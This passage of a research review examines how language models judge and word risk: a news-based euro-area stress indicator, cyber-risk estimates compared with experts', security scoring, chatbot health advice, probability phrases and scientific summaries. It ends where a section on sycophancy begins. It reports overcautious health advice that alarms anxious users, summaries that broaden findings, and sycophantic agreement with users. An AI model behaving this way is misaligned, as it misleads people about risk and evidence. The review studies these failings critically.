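The model first removed articles that weren't mainly about economics or finance, which left 654,000. It then picked out about 146,000 that described a possible trigger, meaning an event that could severely harm the euro area's economy or financial stability within a year. It rated each trigger's probability and severity from 0 to 3. An article from April 2025 about Donald Trump's tariffs and a Wall Street sell-off received a 3 for both. The resulting indicator, SPOT, is the average of probability × severity over all the economic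 articles, counting articles without a trigger as zero.

SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It correlated at 0.75 with CISS, an index of financial stress calculated from market data. These results are weak evidence of foresight, because newspapers report market turmoil while it is happening. According to *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026), the long-standing question in this field is whether text predicts anything that isn't already reflected in prices.

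Kellner and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that estimated the tenth percentile of economic growth in euro area countries over the next quarter and the next year. Growth should fall below this rate only 10% of the time. Adding SPOT improved the model's fit more than adding CISS or indexes of geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty. Combining SPOT with a measure of financial vulnerabilities improved the fit further. This is the best evidence here that a language model's reading of the news contains information about later economic harm.

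But GPT-4o-mini may have drawn on training data about what happened after each article was published. Its training data run to October 2023, and the growth test covers 2005 to early 2024. The prompts told it to use only the article, but that may not have prevented the problem. According to *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models false dates to check whether they used later information in economic forecasts, and none of the modern models passed the strictest test. SPOT rose in 2026 during the war in the Middle East, which the model could not have learned about in training. This shows that the indicator responds to new events, but not that it predicts their economic effects.

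Even if SPOT is useful as an average, its individual ratings could be exaggerated. GPT-4o-mini rated 79% of the triggers severe and another 14% very severe or systemic, and gave 32% a high probability. The growth test doesn't measure how many of those events happened or how much harm they did. SPOT's results would be the same if every rating were half as large, as would the correlations between Kauk's repeated runs.

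Another study, *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), estimates how large losses across the financial system could become when one institution is in trouble. In late 2008, estimates from a version of its model that also used financial news differed by 40–50% from those of a version that used only numerical data, and were consistently more severe. The more severe estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, even though they were for a crisis period.

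Central banks also use language models to interpret forecasts from other methods. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, trains a neural network on more than a hundred daily market indicators. The network predicts gaps between the direct euro–yen exchange rate and the rate implied by trading through the dollar. These gaps widen when markets are under strain. The network also identifies the indicators behind each forecast, and a language model then searches the news for an explanation. In a policy brief on this work, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report that the system identified stress about three months ahead in data it had not been trained on. The neural network made those predictions, so they don't test whether the language model's explanations were right.

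## Model estimates of risk compared with experts'

Researchers can test whether models exaggerate risk by asking specialists the same questions. Two studies of cybersecurity did this, and in both the models' estimates were lower on average than the specialists'. In health, by contrast, critics accuse models of treating trivial worries as dangers, and a study of verbal probabilities found that models tend to choose words too strong for the numbers. Only the study of verbal probabilities checked models against known figures. The other comparisons rely on human judgement, which may be wrong.

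### How to estimate the damage from ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine types of cyberattack. For each type they multiply four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would be about five times as high.

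An attack works only if every step works, so the researchers calculate its chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of each step succeeding, given that the step before it did. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as breaking into a network, moving through it and copying data.

To connect the factors to AI, the researchers use tasks from two benchmarks, hacking puzzles from Cybench and real software flaws from BountyBench. They ask an expert to suppose that attackers have an AI that can solve a particular task and all easier ones, and then to estimate a factor, such as the number of attackers.

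Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine attack types, in which a group of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data and encrypts its files. For each factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round for this attack type alone, and the whole process takes weeks or months.

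Murray and colleagues relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, for the other eight types, and also ran it on the ransomware case for comparison. They wrote five personas, each describing a security expert with a different background, hoping to get a range of opinions. In the prompt, they gave Claude the factor's value without AI, then told it to break the test task into steps, judge how hard each was, make a first estimate, consider what the estimate's range implied and give a final answer.

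### Lower numbers and less disagreement

Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. Murray and colleagues write that Claude agrees with the more "conservative" human experts. "Conservative" here means giving low estimates, though in safety work it usually means erring towards more danger.

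Gaps in the separate factors multiply, so someone who puts three factors at half the experts' values gets an eighth of their total. In the ransomware case, the increase in total risk that the human experts estimated was at times more than ten times Claude's estimate. Some of that difference comes from a few very high human estimates, which pulled the experts' average above the middle half of their distribution. A typical expert's estimate was therefore probably closer to Claude's than the experts' average was.

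Claude's five personas also disagreed with one another less than the nine people did. This may be real agreement, but one model given five descriptions lacks the varied experience of five experts. The personas' agreement is therefore weak evidence that their estimates are right, as was the narrow spread of the 241 models' extinction estimates. A second round of estimates, which usually helps human panels, didn't noticeably improve Claude's.

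The human experts became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense, because nobody had yet seen such systems in use. Claude's uncertainty followed no clear pattern. Its narrow ranges also affected the totals, because the researchers calculate the average of a quantity from its most likely value m and its lowest and highest possible values, a and b:

average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

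Suppose that, without AI, the most likely number of attackers is 20, but it could be as low as 10 or as high as 120. The average is 35. If a model keeps 20 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 15–25, the average falls to 20 and the estimated risk drops by over 40%.

Claude's estimates implied that, for ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, attackers with current AI would do less damage than attackers without it. Claude's explanations were that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That could be true in some cases, but Murray and colleagues found that the narrow ranges contributed to the fall in estimated damage. They warn that Claude's totals may all be too low and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

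### A more capable AI and a lower risk

Claude's estimates also failed a test that requires no expert. If one AI can solve the three easiest tasks and a second can solve those three and a harder one, the second can't add less risk, because attackers can use it to do everything they could do with the first. Yet for some factors, Claude gave a lower value when the AI could solve the harder task.

If a model predicts 3,000 attacks a year with the weaker AI and 2,500 with the stronger one, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever the true figures are. Such estimates are incoherent, meaning that they contradict each other. Psychologists test people for coherence in a similar way. Someone who thinks a flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood from any cause has committed the conjunction fallacy, and we can tell this without checking flood records. Zhou, Wang and colleagues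 (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, included this fallacy in a broad test of rationality, on which larger models generally did better.

Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have reacted to how relevant each task was to a particular step of the attack, or that its estimate of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. Neither explanation removes the contradiction. They told Claude in the prompt that the AI could solve all the tasks up to and including the one described, so even if the ranking was wrong, the second AI could do everything the first could.

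They also suggest that seeing all the tasks at once may have encouraged the human experts to give higher estimates for harder tasks. The experts' estimates of total risk did rise steadily with difficulty, but part of that rise may be due to how the questions were presented.

Passing the test does not prove good judgement either. One expert gave the same estimate for every task on one factor, which always satisfies the rule but ignores anything the tasks might show about AI. Another gave a value one third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked it.

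### Scoring a supplier's security

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five models with 50 professionals on a more routine task. Each model and professional took the role of an analyst checking a business partner that needed access to the company's network. The partner had answered 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures. It reported, for example, that its inventory covered about 98% of its equipment and that all employees took security training once a year. The analyst scored the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Each model scored the answers five times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

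| Who scored the answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Senior staff and specialists (32 people) | 3.87 |
| All professionals (50 people) | 3.60 |
| Less senior staff and others (18 people) | 3.12 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 |

The senior group scored the risks highest. The five models averaged 1.94, which was 1.93 points below the senior group and 1.18 below the others. The models largely agreed with the professionals about which answers were more worrying (the correlation between their average scores was 0.81), so the main difference was in how high they scored.

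Pinto and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the models consistently underestimate risk. ChatGPT's scores did not differ significantly from those of the less senior group (p = 0.32). On three of the 18 questions, at least one model gave a higher score than the professionals' average. For example, Gemini gave the partner's incomplete software inventory 5.8, compared with the professionals' 5.5.

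"Underestimate" also implies that there is a correct score, and a fictional partner doesn't have one. The researchers defined only the ends of the scale, so a 3 could mean a small chance of serious harm to one person and a large chance of minor harm to another. The professionals' scores for a typical question had a standard deviation of 2.44 points, more than the 1.66-point gap between their average and the models'. Many professionals must therefore have given scores as low as the models did.

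The largest gap was on the equipment inventory, where the professionals averaged 3.7 and the models about 1.2. The models seem to have treated 98% coverage as nearly perfect, while the professionals worried about the missing 2%. Their concern is reasonable because an attacker needs only one forgotten machine, but the partner didn't say what the missing machines are or what they connect to.

The partner's answers may explain more of the difference. Pinto and colleagues modelled them on real assessments, in which suppliers tend to describe their own security favourably and admit a few weaknesses. Such answers support a low score. An experienced analyst who has seen suppliers overstate their security might still distrust the answers, and that outside evidence could justify a higher score. The study doesn't show whether the professionals reasoned this way. Only 21 of the 50 worked mainly in information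 security, and most of the rest in other areas of technology.

### Trivial worries about health

*Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, argues that models' health advice is too alarming. It says developers have trained models to err so strongly on the side of safety that they frighten people who have little to fear. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask about a remote danger, receive a list of symptoms to watch for, and spend the evening checking for them. Guo and colleagues say such advice can also cause physical harm, for example through excessive washing, unnecessary medical tests or avoiding clinics for fear of infection.

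They tested three chatbots on 21 questions in August 2025. Two of the researchers, who have or have had the disorder, drew the questions from their own past, present or imagined worries. One of the two then labelled the answers without being shown which chatbot had written each one.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 13 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
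| Suggested an unnecessary medical visit | 11 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Emphasised worst-case outcomes | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Reinforced "what if" thinking | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

One user asked about rabies after a dog passed very close on the road and might have touched them. Gemini advised treating any skin that the dog's saliva might have reached and contacting medical authorities immediately. GPT-5 and Qwen called the risk very low. In a separate example, chosen to trip the models up, a user had a small but deep wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini usually told the user to seek immediate medical attention, and Qwen gave much the same advice. Their answers fit the word "bat" and the mention of rabies better than the injury the user described.

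These results support criticism of Gemini more than criticism of chatbots in general. They barely support the claim that models reinforce "what if" thinking, since that label applied to only one answer in 21 for each model. When a second person labelled ten of the answers, the two raters agreed on that label no more often than chance would predict. No clinician checked the labels. The test also included no real emergencies, so a chatbot that told everyone not to worry would have done very well.

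The case for caution is that missing a serious illness is usually much worse than sending a healthy person to a doctor. If p is the probability of serious illness, advising a visit makes sense when

p × cost of a missed illness > (1 − p) × cost of a needless visit

If missing an illness is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary doctor's visit, recommending a visit is justified whenever the probability of illness is above about 0.1%. A chatbot can therefore recommend a doctor without exaggerating that probability. Similarly, when a user worried about catching a brain infection from shower water, Gemini called the risk "extremely low" but still listed symptoms to watch for.

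Guo and colleagues reply that this calculation leaves out much of the harm to anxious people. If the missed illness is only 50 times as bad as the needless visit and the distress that comes with it, the threshold rises to about 2%. They cite earlier research suggesting that 30–50% of people who look up health questions online already have health anxiety, so the distress would affect many users. They accept some overcaution as a temporary compromise while models are poor at telling trivial worries from serious ones. They would prefer a model that can tell them apart, which would reduce false alarms without missing more illnesses.

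### Putting a probability into words

Even an accurate number can mislead if a model describes it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a July 2026 study, tested how nine models describe figures from imaginary forecasts. One prompt gave the model 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, from a system forecasting the chance of catastrophic floods next year. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

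The uncertainty depends on how tightly the estimates cluster. The forecast is fairly firm if nearly all the estimates are close to 0.08, but not if they are scattered between 0.01 and 0.3. The researchers varied the likelihood and the clustering separately, repeated each question ten times, and used the same figures in stories about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights.

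A model was consistent if it chose the same phrase each time it received the same figures. It was calibrated if it used stronger phrases for higher numbers and used the whole list. The forecasts were invented, so calibration in this study does not refer to how often predicted events happen.

A model that calls every probability from 5% to 95% "likely" is perfectly consistent, but readers can't learn anything about the forecast from its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came close to this when describing uncertainty. It gave the same answer every time, for a consistency score of 1.0, but scored only 0.37 out of 1 for calibration because it used moderate phrases however certain or uncertain the forecast was. Its calibration score for likelihood was much higher, at 0.96. No model scored above 0.40 for calibration on uncertainty, although GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty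 differently.

The difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words rather than in the arithmetic. The researchers also tried giving the models the most likely value and a measure of the clustering, so that they had nothing to calculate, and the scores did not improve.

The researchers also compared the likelihood phrases with published probability ranges for such phrases, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated the likelihood. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only one percentage point on average, while most of the others, which are mainly small models, made much larger errors.

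The test covered only converting numbers to words. The paper cites Eikema and colleagues (2025), who tested the reverse by asking models to assign probabilities to phrases that express likelihood, and found that models use these phrases inconsistently. A model that reads a report of a "likely" bank failure and restates the risk as a percentage could therefore add an error.

People have trouble with these words too. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. According to the same study, much of the public alarm that followed arose because the announcement did not make this distinction clear.

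### Experts as a standard

The studies differ in much more than their field, so they don't establish that models play down cyber risk and play up medical risk. Murray and colleagues asked for numbers and supplied a baseline, which may have kept Claude's estimates close to it. Guo and colleagues sent worried questions to chatbots and judged the advice they gave. A model's low probability in the first setting could be consistent with cautious advice in the second. To isolate the effect of the field, researchers would have to ask the same models similar questions about both subjects and compare the answers with those of equally qualified specialists.

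Pinto and colleagues report scores from two groups of people for the same questions, which makes the effect of the reference group easier to see. ChatGPT scored 0.95 points below the senior group but only 0.20 below the other group. Whether it underestimated risk depends largely on whose judgement is treated as correct. Senior staff may score risks higher because they have seen more go wrong, or because finding risks is a large part of their job. The study can't separate these explanations, and its statistical tests compare models with people but don't compare the two groups of people.

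Experts' experience also helps less when they have to estimate something nobody has observed. No data connect success on a hacking puzzle to the number of companies that criminals will attack, so Murray and colleagues' experts had to guess at the connection. Even the figures for attacks without AI are poor, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Only nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and some were as confident in their estimates that were far from the group's average as in those close to it.

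Researchers could settle some of this by giving an AI to one group of testers but not to another and comparing how often each group's attacks succeed. Murray and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive, cover only existing AI, and are impractical for attacks such as espionage by leading states. For those attacks, a low estimate from Claude could mean that Claude missed a danger or that the experts overrated one, and comparing their estimates can't show which.

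## Findings broadened in scientific summaries

Summaries of research are easier to check than risk estimates because the original text is available. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. Most of the models turned limited findings into broader ones, and asking for accuracy generally made this worse. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but researchers have since found related problems in newer ones.

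### Ten models and three prompts

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They also used 100 full-length articles on clinical studies, each of which an expert had already summarized in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles.

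Each model received one or more of three prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt also told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, wording that had improved models' accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two researchers then coded every text, including the originals. They labelled a text "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of three kinds of broad statement, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed (κ between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

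### Generics, tense and recommendations

Some summaries replaced limited claims with generic ones, which give no number or frequency. According to one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, so a reader can't tell what the trial established.

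A change of tense can also broaden a finding. In another trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense turns a result about the people in one trial into a claim about coffee in general.

Models also turned descriptions into recommendations. According to one abstract, the findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", but Claude 2 wrote that government communicators "should consider" more formal designs. A finding can be relevant to people without showing that they should change what they do, because that decision also depends on costs and alternatives.

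The change in the dulaglutide summary is more serious because it leaves out facts that a doctor would need, while the coffee summary keeps the finding and broadens it only slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee count the two changes equally.

### From 20 abstracts to 65 summaries

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised all 100 abstracts with the simple prompt, 65 of its summaries had one. Peters and Chin-Yee call the difference of 45 the overall count of overgeneralisations.

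The overall count compares totals, so it doesn't show how many summaries broadened a restricted abstract. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed three generalised ones.

| | Generalised summary | Restricted summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised abstract | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Restricted abstract | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Only the 80 restricted abstracts could become generalised, and ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of them. Neither 45% nor 48% shows this.

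The two counts can differ much more. Claude 2 broadened the conclusions of 10 abstracts in the full set of 200 and narrowed those of 13. Its overall count was therefore zero, although it changed the scope of 23 conclusions.

Even the count of individual summaries misses some broadening. GPT-4 Turbo replaced a non-generic statement with a generic in 51 of its 200 summaries under the simple prompt, but only 41 summaries counted as newly generalised. This is probably because some of the abstracts already contained another kind of broad statement, so their summaries couldn't count as newly generalised even if they broadened the findings further.

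### Differences between models

The table shows each model's overall count on the 100 medical abstracts, which is the number of generalised summaries minus 20. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee did not report that combination.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
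| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising research because no Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. The evidence is good for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed two. ChatGPT-4.5 had almost the same overall count, yet they list it among the models that did differ significantly. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither is below the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set for this analysis.

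The researchers also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The clearest evidence is LLaMA, whose count rose from 31 to 69 between versions tested with the same prompt and settings. Comparisons within the GPT and Claude families are harder to interpret, because the researchers tested most of the newer versions through websites that don't disclose their settings. Contrary to this trend, ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

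### Compared with human summaries

For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries were more likely than the experts' to contain generalised conclusions (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

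An odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean that generalised conclusions were 4.85 times as common, although Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported it as "five times more likely". Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it:

odds ratio = (65 ÷ 35) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 7.4

That is the odds ratio for ChatGPT-4o's summaries and the medical abstracts, although 65 is only 3.25 times 20. Similarly, if 30% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries were generalised, a little over twice the experts' share.

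The combined figure averages over large differences between models. Relative to the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo tested through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude was not part of this comparison. The experts were writing for doctors. University press offices have more reason to promote a finding and might have done worse.

### Asking for accuracy and lowering the temperature

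Across the models that received it, the accuracy prompt was associated with nearly twice the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The change varied widely between models. DeepSeek's overall count rose from 26 to 67, LLaMA 3.3's rose from 69 to 73, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall.

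Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the accuracy prompt may have produced longer summaries. One broad statement is enough to make a whole summary "generalised", so a longer summary has more chances to contain one, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for length. The researchers tried only one accuracy prompt, so different wording, such as "keep the study's population, dose and dates", might work better.

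Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature 0, where the choice is least random, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend a low temperature for important summaries.

A later study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that advice. It tested whether models preserve an author's certainty when they rewrite a sentence. Models distorted certainty more often, mainly by raising it, when they always chose the most probable next word, which is what temperature 0 is meant to make them do. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns scope and the other certainty. But a user who lowers the temperature to keep a finding narrow might also make the model more likely to overstate how certain the finding is.

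### Why models might broaden findings

Peters and Chin-Yee's main explanation for the broadening is that developers train models to be helpful. People who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach models to leave out qualifications. Earlier research has linked this kind of training to overconfidence, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not compare the same model before and after it. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a "research preview" still in development, broadened findings less than most other new models. That fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because ChatGPT-4.5 is only one model and differs from the others in many ways.

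They also mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, but they did not test this either. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared scientific models with the general-purpose models they were built from. The scientific versions were less confident by internal measures but more assertive in their wording. Extra training can therefore make a model sound surer than its own probabilities justify. These models were trained on scientific papers, though, so the result doesn't show that training on human ratings has the same effect.

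Models may also have learned the habit by training on scientists' own papers. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 claims from machine-learning papers in *RIGOURATE* to measure how far authors overstate their results. Learning from such papers would help explain why Peters and Chin-Yee got much the same results when they repeated their tests, but not why models trained on similar text differed so much.

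The most direct test so far concerns how models interpret generics. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The people and models rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For generics, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek's 0.53 higher.

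They also asked people and models which wording best reports a medium-sized finding. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that this wording was "confident" or easy for non-experts to use. This supports the idea that a model can favour broad wording as a way to communicate clearly. However, DeepSeek mostly preferred "this study suggests", even though an earlier version had broadened the findings of many abstracts. A model's stated preference may therefore not predict how it writes summaries.

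### Is broader always worse?

Some broad statements are justified. If many large trials have shown that a drug lowers the risk of heart attacks, a summary of one of them can reasonably say so in the present tense. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from cautious wording rather than exaggeration. He points out that researchers routinely generalise in the discussion sections of their papers, and that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means.

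Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether the broader conclusions were warranted, but they argue that someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the text says. This is a good argument when a model attributes its conclusion to the study, because "The study concluded that the treatment is effective" misreports a study that drew a narrower conclusion, even if the treatment does work. The experts' summaries also show that people can summarise research for doctors without broadening it much.

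The reply doesn't show how much harm the broadening does. Some of the changes mislead readers and others are harmless, but the study doesn't give the proportions. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* overlooks this distinction and says that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is how often LLaMA 3.3's conclusions were broader than the source under the accuracy prompt, and the study didn't test whether those conclusions were inaccurate.

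An abstract can itself overstate a paper's findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, one model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. Checking summaries against abstracts can therefore miss unwarranted claims, as well as count some warranted claims as errors.

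### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on 2026 models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear, but he used only one article and calls the test anecdotal. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on a medical consensus statement. Its result is also encouraging, but one statement can't show how models handle research in general.

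Larger studies have found related errors. Belem and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4-nano, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. On average across the tasks, the models changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of the sentences, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. When writing in the style of a newspaper, Claude and Gemini changed it about 75% of the time. Claude raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced these changes but did not eliminate them.

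A judge model picked which sentence sounded more certain in each comparison. Its choices matched the average human view more closely than a typical person's did, but people often disagreed with one another.

Claude's advantage doesn't appear in a test of longer reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined seven systems that read many documents and write reports with citations. For each major conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. Depending on the set of questions, 25–27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with 45–54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85–93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates aren't comparable with the 2025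 figures, because the judge compared conclusions with all the cited evidence rather than one abstract.

Newer models can often detect such errors when asked. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied a research question. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 falsely claimed 138 times that a cited paper had nearly answered a question, when the paper differed from the question in several important ways. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 120 of those claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

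Zyskind then used a template to build answers from the models' separate judgments and checks. Astra plainly called an unstudied question open in 8% of its answers without the template and 95% with it. Simply asking models to state their judgment first helped much less, raising the share of such answers across six systems from 52% to 63%. The test measured how much of a question a paper covers, not how widely its findings apply, so the method might work less well on summaries.

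Giving a model more information may not help much. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of 200 clinical trials. Unsupported claims were the most common problem. Adding a system that retrieved related medical knowledge raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013.

### From one incident to a systemic risk

The same three changes could turn a report of one incident into a claim of systemic risk. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only scientific texts, so this application of their categories is not one of their findings. The invented example below starts with a payment outage.

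| Change | Sentence | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | During a two-day outage at one payment firm in March, nine of the region's 30 banks could not send payments. | – |
| Past to present | Nine of the region's 30 banks cannot send payments when the firm has an outage. | Whether the banks have since arranged a backup |
| Quantified to generic | Banks cannot send payments when a payment firm has an outage. | How many other banks depend on a single firm |
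| Description to recommendation | Regulators should treat payment firms as a systemic risk. | Whether an outage would spread, how much harm it would do and how likely that is |

Each sentence seems to go only slightly further than the one before, but the last is a claim about a whole system based on nine banks. The report supports only one of the four parts of a risk claim, the event.

The last step adds a claim that the report doesn't make. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims, distinguishes broadening a point in the source from adding one that the source doesn't address. The report doesn't address whether the outage could spread to the rest of the financial system, so "systemic" is an addition. A reader who checks only whether the summary kept the numbers and dates could miss the addition.

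The example in Peters and Chin-Yee's material closest to systemic risk is about harm from disinformation. An abstract reported that disinformation had weakened participants' beliefs about climate change in an experiment, but ChatGPT-4 wrote that exposure to it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". In finance, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes test texts designed to provoke similar errors. For example, a model could omit the region, period and type of client when reporting that the use of digital advice tools rose 12% in one quarter among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region. This example illustrates an error the researchers wanted to catch and doesn't measure how often models make it.

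Scientific summaries also differ from conversations about danger. Someone who asks what an outage means wants a conclusion that goes beyond the report, so going beyond it isn't an error in itself.

Broadening can also make a risk look smaller. If the report had said that all nine banks were sending payments again on the third day, a model could summarize this as "banks recover quickly from payment outages". The coffee summary broadened a reassuring result in the same way.

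## Chatbots' agreement with users, compared with people's

Models broadened scientific findings even for users who had expressed no opinion. When users do take a side, models tend to support it much more often than people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science* that compared eleven models with people who give personal advice. The same tendency may affect claims about danger, but no published experiment appears to have tested this with systemic risk, and the closest medical studies support it only weakly.

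### Eleven models and three sets of prompts

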